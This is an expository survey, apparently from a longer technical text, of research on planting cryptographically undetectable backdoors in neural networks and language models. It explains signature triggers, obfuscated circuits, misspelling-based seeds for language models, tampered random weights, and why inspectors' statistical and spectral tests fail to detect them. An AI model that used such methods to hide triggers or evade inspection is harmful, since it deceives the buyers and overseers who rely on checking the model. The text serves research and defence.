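A customer of the profile-cleaning service has an application with a valid signature. The backdoor is non-replicable if having this application doesn't help the customer make new ones with valid signatures.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two attackers. Both have the backdoored model, but only the first can request triggered versions of any inputs. Each must produce two nearby inputs with different labels, and the first may not reuse any of the triggered inputs it received. A backdoor is non-replicable if access to triggered inputs raises the chance of success by at most a negligible amount. The definition must be comparative because the original classifier may have natural adversarial examples.

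The proof considers the pair produced by the attacker with access to triggered inputs. If the pair's labels depend on a valid signature, that signature is a forgery, because the attacker never received it, and this happens with negligible probability. Otherwise the pair is an ordinary adversarial example, which an attacker without triggered inputs could also find. This second attacker generates its own signing and verification keys, puts the new verification key into the model and runs the first attacker's program, making every triggered input the program requests. The resulting pair also works on the real model, because its labels don't depend on a signature.

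In the loan example, a customer can submit the same triggered application twice, but changing one digit of the income makes the signature invalid. Snoogle can therefore charge for every application. This requires strong unforgeability, because in a weaker scheme a customer might be able to turn one valid signature into another for the same application.

The checksum version is replicable. So is the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in random weights, because anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can recover the key.

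### The size of the trigger

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a signature has 256 bits and Snoogle stores each of these bits, and the bit y, in the lowest binary digit of a different number. The trigger then changes at most 257 numbers, or 0.17% of the picture, each by one step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. On average, about half the digits will already be right, so those numbers won't change.

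With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 length of this change is at most √257/255, or about 0.06. The white patch of nine greyscale pixels in the previous section had a length of 3. Randomized smoothing is a possible remedy because the signature trigger is short.

Common signatures are longer. Ngo and colleagues used Ed25519, whose signatures are 512 bits long, and Dilithium2, a scheme meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, whose signatures are 2,420 bytes long. The table applies the same calculation to both schemes.

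| Signature | Bits | Most numbers changed | Share of the picture | Greatest ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit example | 256 | 257 | 0.17% | 0.06 |
| Ed25519 | 512 | 513 | 0.34% | 0.09 |
| Dilithium2 | 19,360 | 19,361 | 12.9% | 0.55 |

A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 numbers, so a Dilithium2 signature doesn't fit into one at one bit per number.

### A working version for images

Ngo and colleagues built the backdoor for image classifiers and tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A decoder reads a message and a signature from the lowest digits of certain pixels and passes them to a verifier, which runs as a separate program alongside the network. If the signature is valid, the program swaps the network's highest score with the score of a wrong label.

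Valid triggers in the test pictures cut a ResNet-18 network's accuracy from 92% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 80% to 1% on ImageNet. Accuracy stayed normal when the researchers put the message and signature in the wrong place, and a single wrong pixel disabled the trigger. The attack also assumes that the attacker can supply unprocessed pictures. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using error-correcting codes to make signature triggers less fragile.

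The main drawback is the delay. Decoding a Dilithium2 signature from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18 on a clean one. The relative delay is smaller for larger networks because they take longer to run anyway, and Ngo and colleagues suggest decoding in parallel to reduce it. The delay could expose the backdoor, since the program has to decode every picture to check for a valid signature. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only a model's answers, but a buyer can also measure how long the answers take.

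The implementation also seems to lose non-replicability. The attacker signs only a text of their choosing and the picture's true label, so the signature isn't tied to the rest of the picture. Someone with one triggered picture could copy its lowest digits into another picture, and the verifier would accept them. In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, the signature covers w, so it becomes invalid when copied to another input.

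### Backdoors that survive further training

A buyer who doesn't look at the weights may still train the network further on new data. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates how a tiny change in each weight alone would affect the loss, which measures the network's errors. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If changing a weight slightly has no effect on the loss, gradient descent leaves that weight as it is. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent for a given loss if this is true of every weight, so that no number of steps changes the network.

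"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" argues that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training on the buyer's data. Those data contain no valid signatures, so the verifier rejects every input. If the verifier's last neuron is a ReLU or switches between 0 and 1, small changes to the verifier's weights don't affect its output, so gradient descent leaves those weights unchanged while it trains the rest of the network.

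*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* also proves that a trainer can make any network persistent for any loss by roughly tripling its size and adding one layer. The proof is for networks that output 0 or 1. The trainer places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final neuron that outputs 1 if their outputs add up to at least 3/2, which amounts to a majority vote.

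Suppose a single weight changes. If it belongs to one of the copies, only that copy's vote can change, and the other two outvote it. If it belongs to the final neuron, the three votes are still all 0 or all 1. The threshold can move from 3/2 to any value between 0 and 3 without affecting the result, and the multiplier on any one vote can change from 1 to any number above −½. Since no small change to a single weight affects the output, the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

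This result is weaker than it sounds. An output that can only be 0 or 1 rarely changes when a weight changes slightly, even without the extra copies, and the majority vote removes the exceptions. A buyer who trained such a network further and saw no change would also know that something was odd.

The proof also considers only one weight at a time. Changing weights in two copies at once can flip two votes and change the answer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a buyer who makes large changes to many weights, prunes the network by deleting some of them, or retrains it from new random values. It also doesn't cover the penalty on large weights that many training procedures add to the loss, because that penalty acts on the weights directly and not through the network's output.

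The more realistic danger for the bank is a verifier that stays fixed while the rest of the network learns. Goldwasser and colleagues give reasons to expect this behavior, but their theorem covers only networks in which no weights change.

### Making the circuit look like a network

Snoogle can build the verifier's logical operations out of neurons, as with the logic puzzles in the previous section, so it doesn't have to deliver the verifier as a separate program.

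Goldwasser and colleagues describe a verifier with only four layers for a lattice-based signature scheme. A valid signature is a string of bits that solves several equations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The verifier multiplies message bits by signature bits, adds up the products for each equation and applies a sine function, which repeats as modular arithmetic does. It then checks whether each result is close enough to zero and accepts the signature only if all the equations hold. Adding the verifier to a network with at least four layers doesn't make the network deeper. The researchers expect it to look more natural than an arbitrary verification program, but they have no proof that it is white-box undetectable.

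### Obfuscating the whole network

Another approach is to make the entire network unreadable with an obfuscator, which rewrites a program so that it computes the same thing but is very hard to understand. Cryptographers have a precise version called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

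Goldwasser and colleagues note that this guarantee does not by itself make a backdoor white-box undetectable. An honestly trained network isn't obfuscated, so an obfuscated one can be distinguished from it. The guarantee also applies only to circuits that produce the same output on every input, and a backdoored circuit's output differs from the honest one's on triggered inputs.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) deal with the first difficulty by assuming that honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks, for instance to protect trade secrets or private training data. An honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a logical circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. Snoogle follows the same steps but inserts a backdoor before obfuscating.

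The construction handles the disagreement on triggered inputs with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long. No efficient algorithm can tell this string from a truly random one. Snoogle picks a secret seed of, say, 128 bits and writes the 256-bit result into the circuit. The backdoor activates only if the input contains a seed that produces this string.

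The proof compares both the honest and the backdoored circuit with a dummy circuit, which has the same mechanism as the backdoored circuit but contains a truly random 256-bit string. The generator can output at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so with probability at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸ no seed produces the dummy's string and no input can activate its backdoor. In that case, the dummy gives the same outputs as the honest circuit on every input, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The dummy and the backdoored circuit differ only in their strings, and no efficient algorithm can tell a random string from a pseudorandom one. Therefore, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the honest network from the backdoored one, even if it can read every weight.

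The seed is the same in every triggered input, so a customer could copy it. The circuit therefore also requires a valid signature on the rest of the input, which makes the backdoor non-replicable. Snoogle stores the seed and the signature in the lowest binary digits of the input values. With enough digits of precision, it can make the change to each value as small as it likes.

This result covers networks of any design whose output doesn't change too abruptly. It applies only if the bank accepts obfuscated networks as normal, so it doesn't cover a bank that insists on a readable one. Kalavasis and colleagues describe obfuscation as reducing white-box access to something close to black-box access. They call their constructions "purely theoretical" and leave practical versions, which would use less rigorous kinds of obfuscation, to future work.

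### Language models

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the construction to language models by putting two models into one obfuscated network. One behaves normally, and the other takes over when the prompt contains the secret seed. Text has no lowest digits to store a seed in, so they assume the attacker can hide bits in ordinary prose. In their example, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit seed would then need 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelled, which a reader would probably notice. This version leaves out the signature, so anyone who extracts the seed from one triggered prompt can use it in others. Kalavasis and colleagues leave a non-replicable version as an open problem.

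Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, built cryptographic backdoors into transformers without relying on this kind of obfuscation. They call these backdoors unelicitable because a defender who has all the weights still can't find an input that activates them. In their experiments, the backdoors also withstood several existing removal methods. They report that the backdoors can be harder to detect than some earlier designs, but they don't claim white-box undetectability, and a defender who examines the weights may still notice the circuit.

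## Hiding a trigger in the random numbers used for training

A buyer can find a signature verifier by reading the weights, and obfuscation hides the verifier only if honest suppliers obfuscate their networks too. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid both problems for a simple kind of network. Snoogle runs the bank's chosen training algorithm on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Even if the bank inspects every weight and the random numbers, it has no efficient test for the backdoor.

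### A network with a random first layer

The training method is Random Fourier Features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. Each neuron has a list g of d weights, one for each number in the input, and an offset b. Its output, called a feature, is

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Here ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of each weight times the matching input number. The algorithm draws every entry of g from the standard normal distribution and draws b uniformly between 0 and 1. Training never changes these values. It only fits the output weights w₁, …, wₘ, and the network's label is the sign of

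w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

Random features are useful because inputs that lie close together get similar features, while distant inputs get unrelated ones. A kernel method classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples, and with enough neurons, the network approximates such a method using much less computation. The first layer should look like random noise whatever the data are, so Snoogle can hide something in it if the result still looks like noise.

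### A key that reverses every feature

The backdoor key, bk, is a list of d numbers. Snoogle activates the backdoor by adding bk to the input x, which gives x′ = x + bk. Snoogle chooses the first layer so that ⟨g, bk⟩ is almost exactly a half-integer, such as −0.5, 1.5 or 2.5, for every neuron.

Suppose that ⟨g, bk⟩ = j + ½ for some whole number j. Then the neuron's output on the triggered input is

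cos(2π(⟨g, x + bk⟩ + b)) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + (2j + 1)π) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

The last step holds because shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of π reverses its sign. Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the label flips.

For example, take a network with two inputs and two neurons, with both offsets at zero. The neurons' weights are (0.3, 0.6) and (−0.9, 0.2), and the key is (1, 2). Their inner products with the key are 1.5 and −0.5. For the application x = (0.1, 0.2), the features are 0.59 and 0.95. With output weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the score is −0.10, so the network refuses the loan. Adding the key changes the input to (1.1, 2.2), the features to −0.59 and −0.95, and the score to +0.10, so the network approves the loan.

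The argument doesn't depend on the output weights. Even if the bank insisted on a method that trains the output layer to resist adversarial examples, the key would still reverse the score. Adding the key reverses the decision, whether it was an approval or a refusal, rather than always producing the same label. Adding it twice restores the original answer.

In the actual construction, the inner products are only close to half-integers, so each feature ends up slightly off from its exact opposite. These errors could add up and change the sign of a score near zero. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the score is never extremely close to zero, and make the errors small enough that their sum can't change its sign. If the assumption fails for some inputs, the key still works on the others.

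### Gaussian pancakes

For an honest neuron, ⟨g, bk⟩ is as likely to fall near a whole number as near a half-integer. Snoogle draws g from a different distribution, informally called "Gaussian pancakes". In most directions it looks exactly like a normal distribution. Along the key's direction, the points gather in thin, evenly spaced layers, one for each half-integer value of ⟨g, bk⟩. The simplest way to draw such a g is to draw an honest one, add a little noise to ⟨g, bk⟩, and keep g only if the result is close enough to a half-integer.

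The layers are 1/γ apart, where γ is the length of the key. In the basic version, the key uses all d inputs and γ is 2√d. With 100 inputs, the key has length 20 and the layers are 0.05 apart. The cloud has a standard deviation of 1, so about 40 layers lie within one standard deviation of its centre.

Snoogle can also restrict the key to a few inputs. It picks d^(1/c) of the d positions at random, where c is a whole number fixed in advance. In those positions it uses pancake weights, and everywhere else it uses ordinary normal weights and sets the key to zero. The key then changes d^(1/c) numbers and has an ℓ2 length of 2d^(1/2c). For an input of a million numbers, the formulas give:

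| c | Numbers changed | ℓ2 length of the key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 63 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.3 |

A smaller key weakens the guarantee of undetectability. The hidden layers occupy only as many dimensions as the key has non-zero entries, and the proof relies on a lattice problem being hard in that many dimensions. A computer can solve such problems almost at once in ten dimensions. The theorem allows any fixed c because it describes what happens as d grows without limit.

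### Why an efficient test would solve lattice problems

The proof of white-box undetectability shows how an efficient test for the backdoor could also be used to detect pancakes. Suppose somebody has an efficient distinguisher for the networks and receives m lists of weights, either all normal or all from the pancake distribution. They use these lists as the first layer, draw the offsets, fit the output weights to the data and run the distinguisher on the finished network. The result is an honest network if the lists are normal, and the network Snoogle would have delivered if they are pancakes. They can therefore use the distinguisher's output to tell which kind of list they received.

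Telling pancakes from normal noise is a form of Continuous Learning With Errors, or CLWE, a problem that Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Continuous LWE*. In CLWE, a solver receives many pairs (y, z). Each y is a list of normal random numbers, and z is

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1),

where u is a secret direction of length 1, e is a little noise, and "mod 1" means that only the fractional part counts. The solver has to tell these pairs from pairs in which z is uniformly random. Anyone who keeps only the pairs with z near ½ and throws away the z is left with pancakes in the first case and plain normal noise in the second. A pancake detector would therefore solve CLWE.

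Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating hard lattice problems when γ is at least 2√n in n dimensions. A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. The problems include estimating the length of the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice and finding a full set of short vectors that point in independent directions.

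The central step of their proof uses the dual lattice, whose points have whole-number inner products with every point of the original lattice. Suppose t = v + r, where v is an unknown point of the dual lattice and r is a short unknown offset. For any point y of the original lattice, ⟨y, v⟩ is a whole number, so ⟨y, r⟩ has the same fractional part as ⟨y, t⟩, which anyone who knows t can compute. With some added noise, y and this fractional part form a CLWE pair whose secret direction is that of r. A CLWE solver can therefore recover r, which gives v, the dual lattice point nearest to t. A quantum procedure uses this method repeatedly to produce shorter and shorter vectors in the original lattice.

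A detector that worked only on typical backdoors of this kind would still yield an algorithm for every lattice, including the hardest ones. This is stronger evidence than most security arguments offer, because it does not require assuming that Snoogle's particular random choices are difficult.

The original proof left open whether the backdoor might be detectable if lattice problems were hard only for non-quantum computers. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) closed this gap with a direct reduction to CLWE from the older Learning With Errors problem, in which the solver must find a secret from noisy linear equations in modular arithmetic. Combined with earlier work, the reduction bases the hardness of CLWE on the difficulty of lattice problems for non-quantum algorithms. However, for CLWE in n dimensions, the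 lattice has only about √n dimensions. The paper also proves a hardness result for sparse secrets that takes into account how many positions a tester would have to consider.

Without the noise, every ⟨g, bk⟩ would be exactly a half-integer, and an efficient method based on the LLL algorithm, a standard tool for finding short lattice vectors, would recover the key. Snoogle wants thin layers so that the trigger works reliably, but their thickness can shrink no faster than a fixed power of 1/d.

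### Why spectral tests fail

A spectral test of the first layer would compute the covariance matrix of the weight lists and check whether the variance differs from 1 in any direction. The pancakes are far from normally distributed along the key's direction, but their variance there is almost exactly 1.

Rounding has a similar effect. If someone rounds the heights of a million people to the nearest millimetre, the mean and variance hardly change, but anyone who knows the unit can see at once that every height is a whole number of millimetres. The pattern in Snoogle's layers is just as obvious to anyone who knows the key, but a tester without the key doesn't know which direction to look in.

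With enough samples, even the tiny difference in variance would be detectable. Bruna and colleagues describe an algorithm for CLWE that computes the covariance matrix, in time that grows as exp(γ²). For a key with ten non-zero entries, γ² is 40 and exp(γ²) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. For 100 entries, exp(γ²) has 174 digits. These numbers leave out constants in the exponent, so they only indicate how fast the running time grows.

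Bruna and colleagues also proved a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, which use the samples only through averages. When γ is on the order of √n, such algorithms need exponentially many queries or exponentially precise answers. The bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues cite similar earlier bounds for closely related problems as evidence that many families of tests may fail, including spectral tests and tests based on low-degree polynomials. These bounds don't cover algorithms that use the samples in other ways, such as LLL, which can succeed when there is no noise.

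A tester with unlimited time could try every possible direction and would then need only a moderate number of neurons to expose the backdoor. The backdoor is therefore computationally but not statistically undetectable.

### A version with ReLU neurons

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction to show that the idea doesn't depend on cosines. Each neuron computes ReLU(⟨g, x⟩) with random weights g, and the network outputs an approval if the average over all neurons exceeds a threshold τ. The training data determine only τ.

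Here Snoogle's secret is a direction s of length 1 with fewer than √d non-zero entries. It draws the weights so that their variance is 1 + θ along s and 1 in every direction perpendicular to s. To trigger the backdoor, it adds λs to the input, where λ is larger than 1/θ. This makes the neurons' inputs vary more, and because ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, the average output rises. If a neuron's input is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average output is σ/√(2π).

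Suppose θ = 0.5, λ = 3, and x has length 1 and is at right angles to s. Before the change, σ is 1 and the average output is about 0.40. After the change, the variance is 1 + 9 × 1.5 = 14.5, so the average output is about 1.52. That exceeds any threshold up to 1, the limit that Goldwasser and colleagues assume. The trigger can turn a refusal into an approval, but not the reverse.

To find s, a tester would have to solve the sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) problem, which means detecting whether a few coordinates share a slight excess of variance. A true variance of 1.5 doesn't stand out, because in an honest layer with as many neurons as inputs, chance alone produces a direction in which the measured variance is about 4. There are also far too many sparse directions to check them all. The proof relies on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns a random network of n people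 in which each pair are friends with probability ½. According to the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell whether somebody has secretly made all members of a group friends with one another if the group is much smaller than √n.

This construction is a weaker demonstration than the cosine one. For any input of length 1, the average output of many random neurons is close to 0.40, so a threshold can hardly separate good applications from bad ones. Much of the trigger's effect also comes from making the input longer. In the example, the same change would give an average of about 1.26 in an honest network, which also exceeds a threshold of 1. Goldwasser and colleagues give only a proof sketch and say that they made no effort to optimise the construction. It has still been influential, and a 2026 backdoor for pre-trained image classifiers is also based on sparse PCA.

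### An implementation in 2026

For four years, the cosine construction existed only as a proof. In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues published *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. They wanted to know whether planting the backdoor takes special cryptographic software, and found that NumPy and SciPy, two standard Python libraries for numerical work, were enough.

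Their main network had 64 inputs and 1,200 neurons, and the key had ten non-zero entries. They trained the output weights on 6,000 examples. The backdoored network was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key changed 86.9% of the predictions, although the theorem guarantees a change on practically every input.

Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to the thickness of the layers. Their program had allowed ⟨g, bk⟩ to lie up to 0.1 away from a half-integer, and the errors added up across 1,200 neurons. When they reduced the tolerance to 0.001, the key changed 99.8% of predictions. Drawing weights and discarding the unsuitable ones becomes slow at such tolerances. For keys with 32 or more entries, filling the first layer takes between 10 million and 100 million draws. They therefore derived an exact method that picks a layer, then a position inside it, and then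 the remaining coordinates, without discarding any draws. With this method, the key changed 99.9% of predictions.

Six statistical tests compared backdoored networks with clean ones. The table gives the results for the main network at the looser tolerance. A p-value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence of a difference.

| What the test examined | Result |
|---|---|
| First-layer weights: fit to the normal distribution (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | p = 0.394 |
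| First-layer weights: normality (Shapiro–Wilk) | p = 0.178 |
| First-layer weights: directions with unusual variance | none found |
| Distribution of output scores | p = 0.081 |
| Share of inputs given each label | p = 0.737 |
| Shape of the distribution of confidence margins | p = 0.306 |

No test found a difference at the tighter tolerance either. Collins and colleagues then tried ten combinations of sizes, with up to 128 inputs, 2,400 neurons and 40 key entries. No test on the weights or the outputs gave a p-value below 0.05. They had expected a key to be easier to detect when it covers a larger share of the inputs. But in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, more key entries mean a lattice problem with more dimensions, which suggests that such a key would be harder to detect.

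These results show that the mechanism works, but they are weak evidence of undetectability. To check that their tests were powerful enough, Collins and colleagues also ran them on pairs of clean networks and again found no differences. This comparison shows that the tests rarely give false positives, but not that they would catch a backdoor. Showing that would require a backdoored network known to be detectable. Collins and colleagues also didn't try a lattice attack on the weights, the kind of attack that the hardness assumption is about. Such an attack might well succeed with so few dimensions and such thin layers. They warn that their results don't show these sizes to be cryptographically meaningful. They also didn't test an adversary who adapts its queries, which they leave to future work.

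### Adversarial examples without the key

A more basic objection is that the key may give Snoogle little advantage over others. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in this construction an efficient attacker without the key can outperform the key holder, an observation they credit in a footnote to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. They give no derivation, but a short calculation, which is not theirs, illustrates the problem.

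Take two inputs x and x′ at distance r, multiply their features φ(x) and φ(x′), average over all random choices of g and b, and double the result. This gives the similarity function that the honest network approximates:

exp(−2π²r²).

It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls very quickly:

| Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.000000003 |

At distance 1 the similarity is about 3 in a billion, so the two inputs have practically unrelated features. If a customer moves an application by 1 in a random direction, the new score is almost unrelated to the old one, and the decision will change about half the time unless one label dominates. Ten random attempts would all fail to change the decision only about once in a thousand times. The customer can do this with a few queries, without the key or the weights. Snoogle's key has a length of 20 if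 it has 100 non-zero entries, and even a key with a single non-zero entry would have length 2.

The implementation offers some support for this. As a control, Collins and colleagues added a random fake key to the inputs, and it changed 48.9% of the predictions. They conclude that the backdoor responds only to the real key. But if the fake key was about as long as the real one, a random shift of that length flips nearly half of all decisions. The real key is therefore not the only way to change a decision, although it is more reliable and works without any queries.

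Rescaling the inputs doesn't help Snoogle, because the non-zero entries of the key have a typical size of 2 on whatever scale the network uses. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding the key pushes many pixels outside the permitted range. If they run from 0 to 255, a change of 2 is hard to see, but changing one pixel by a single brightness step moves the picture by a distance of 1. The network treats two pictures that far apart as unrelated, so it could hardly learn anything from examples.

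Goldwasser and colleagues estimated that natural adversarial examples need a change of about √d, far more than the key requires. That estimate comes from a general result for any non-trivial classifier, and a particular classifier can have much closer adversarial examples. In networks with random cosine features, honest models have them at distance 1, so the construction alone can't show that a backdoor can hide in an otherwise robust network. This doesn't affect the proof that the backdoor is undetectable.

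### What the bank can still do

Because this backdoor is replicable, a bank that obtains one triggered input and its original can recover the key and use it as evidence. In a backdoored network with 1,200 neurons, almost all of them would have an inner product with the key within 0.1 of a half-integer, compared with about 240 in an honest network of the same size. Collins and colleagues add that repeated use of the backdoor could leave a pattern in the bank's records, because the same shift would recur in many otherwise unrelated applications.

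The bank could also prevent this backdoor by drawing the first layer's random weights itself and checking that the finished network contains them, because Snoogle tampers only with those weights.

Both constructions cover only networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay fixed during training. In most neural networks, gradient descent changes the random starting weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in those weights could survive such training, and Collins and colleagues didn't test it.

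## Backdoors in deep and pre-trained networks

The white-box proofs of 2022 and 2024 cover networks with more than one hidden layer only if honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks. Three papers from 2026 go further. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test, however long it runs, can reliably find their backdoor in a certain class of deep networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues alter ordinary pre-trained image classifiers and prove that no efficient test can tell an altered classifier from the original with random noise added to its weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also deals with ordinary image classifiers, but its claim of undetectability is a conjecture.

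### A deep network with a frozen first layer

The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The trainer draws every entry from the standard normal distribution, and training never changes it.
- The rest of the network, g, is bi-Lipschitz. This means that there are positive numbers α and β such that α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for all u and v.
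- The inputs are lists of whole numbers from a limited range, such as brightness levels from 0 to 255.

Random compression roughly preserves the distances between data points (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so people often use it to shrink data before further processing. The second condition is more restrictive. The trainer can use many later layers and train all of them, but can't use ordinary ReLU neurons. The paper replaces these with leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope such as 0.01 instead of setting them to 0.

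The second condition also excludes later layers with fewer outputs than inputs, so the network can output an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the input), but it can't output ten class scores if m is 256. A user can attach a classifier to the embedding, but the theorem doesn't cover the classifier's labels.

### A change with almost no effect

The backdoor key is a list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1. Snoogle chooses A so that Az, the list of inner products between A's rows and z, is almost zero. Because A(x + z) = Ax + Az, x and x + z give almost the same result after the first layer. The later layers can multiply the remaining difference by at most β, so the outputs are almost the same too.

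For example, let z be (1, 1, −1, 1) and let A have the rows (0.9, −0.4, 1.1, 0.6) and (0.5, 1.2, 0.3, −1.4). Both rows have an inner product of 0 with z. The first layer maps both (10, 20, 30, 40) and (11, 21, 29, 41) to (58, −18).

This key changes every number in the application but preserves the decision, whereas the key from the cosine construction reverses it. Snoogle can also add 50z, which changes each number by 50 and makes the small difference in the output at most 50 times as large.

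To get A, Snoogle first picks z at random. For each row, it then picks a tiny target value and draws the row from the normal distribution, conditional on the row's inner product with z equaling the target. This is the same as drawing an honest row and adding the multiple of z that corrects the inner product. With 10,000 inputs, the correction typically moves each weight by about 0.01, while the weights are typically about 1 in size. The rest of the training is identical to honest training.

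### Why the weights look honest

The corrections are small, but they all point along z, so their size alone doesn't prove they are undetectable. The proof instead relies on counting the possible keys. Let N(A) be the number of lists z of +1s and −1s for which no entry of Az is larger than κ√n, where κ is a small number.

Honest matrices have such keys too. There are 2ⁿ candidates, and each one works with probability about (0.8κ)ᵐ, so the average number of keys is about 2ⁿ(0.8κ)ᵐ. This exceeds 1 once κ is above roughly 1.25 × 2^(−n/m). With 1,000 inputs and 100 rows, this threshold is about 0.001.

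Snoogle's procedure produces each matrix A with a probability density proportional to its density under honest training times N(A), the number of keys for A. A matrix with 20% more keys than average therefore comes up 20% more often than in honest training. If every matrix had the same number of keys, the two distributions would be identical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number typically deviates from its average by a fraction of about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, provided m isn't very small. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the average size of this fractional deviation, so it is at most of the same order.

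Cryptographers have long built functions with collisions that only their makers know. Those functions usually rely on modular arithmetic, whose symmetry keeps the number of solutions almost constant. A neural network computes with real numbers, so similar candidates give similar results and the number of keys varies more. Most of the variation comes from pairs of candidates that are almost at right angles, because there are vastly more of these pairs, even though each is only weakly correlated.

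The sum-of-squares test from the first section detects part of what remains. Each backdoored row has almost no component along z, so the sum of all squared weights is on average too small by about m, the number of rows. For a first layer with 256 rows and 784 columns, the shortfall is about 256, while the sum in a layer without a backdoor has a standard deviation of about 634. Someone using this test to guess whether a single network is backdoored would be right about 58% of the time.

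### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the strength of a backdoor by comparing two distances between outputs. For any input x, the key holder can bring the outputs for x and x + z to within δ₀ of each other. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one pair of different inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other, even given all the weights. The backdoor strength is δ₁/δ₀, and the key gives an advantage only if this ratio is above 1.

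The bound on outsiders comes from the lower half of the bi-Lipschitz condition. If an outsider found two inputs with nearly equal outputs, the first layer's outputs for those inputs would also be nearly equal. The difference between the inputs would be a list of small whole numbers that A maps almost to zero. Earlier work showed that an efficient method for finding such lists would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

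Let d be the number of layers and s the slope of the leaky ReLU. Let γ limit how unevenly each later layer stretches its inputs, with γ = 1 meaning that it stretches all of them equally. Apart from a constant factor, the strength is at least

sᵈ · 2^(n/m) / (γ^(d−1) · √n · m^(½+ε)),

where ε can be any positive number. Suppose a network has a million inputs, a first layer with 1,000 rows, ten layers in total, a slope of 0.01 and γ = 1. Then 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰¹. The slopes reduce this by a factor of 10²⁰ and the remaining terms by about 30,000, so the strength is still about 10²⁷⁶. The total variation distance would be around 0.03, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

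A real network couldn't reach this strength with ordinary weights. The proof allows weights with as many digits as necessary, but the common 32-bit format stores only about seven significant digits. If Snoogle rounded its weights to that format, the errors over a million inputs would leave the entries of Az at about 0.00002. The outputs would still be very close, but much less close than in the theorem.

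### A demonstration on pictures of clothes

Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small version for Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The first layer was a frozen 256 × 784 matrix, with one column per pixel. A penalty during training kept the later layers close to the required form. A linear classifier on top of the embedding reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for a linear model applied directly to the pictures.

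They then added a scaled-up copy of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. The changed picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another boot's was. They first had to make the pictures greyer to leave room for the change, and this lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%.

The demonstration shows that such a network can learn a useful task and that the key works. It does little to test the theorem, because at this size 2^(n/m) is only about 8 and √(nm) is about 450, so the formula for the strength gives a value below 1 unless the unknown constant is large. The researchers left the total variation distance at this size for future work.

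In a separate experiment, they planted keys in single layers with 100 inputs and ran three algorithms that look for competing solutions. The table compares the length of Az for the planted key with the shortest length the algorithms found. A shorter Az means a closer collision.

| Rows in the layer | Planted key | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
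| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

The planted keys were between 200 million and 400 million times better than anything the algorithms found. The researchers also tried the LLL algorithm, which recovers the key if Az is extremely close to zero, so Snoogle can't make Az arbitrarily small. On layers with up to 50 inputs, and 10 inputs for every 3 rows, LLL failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3).

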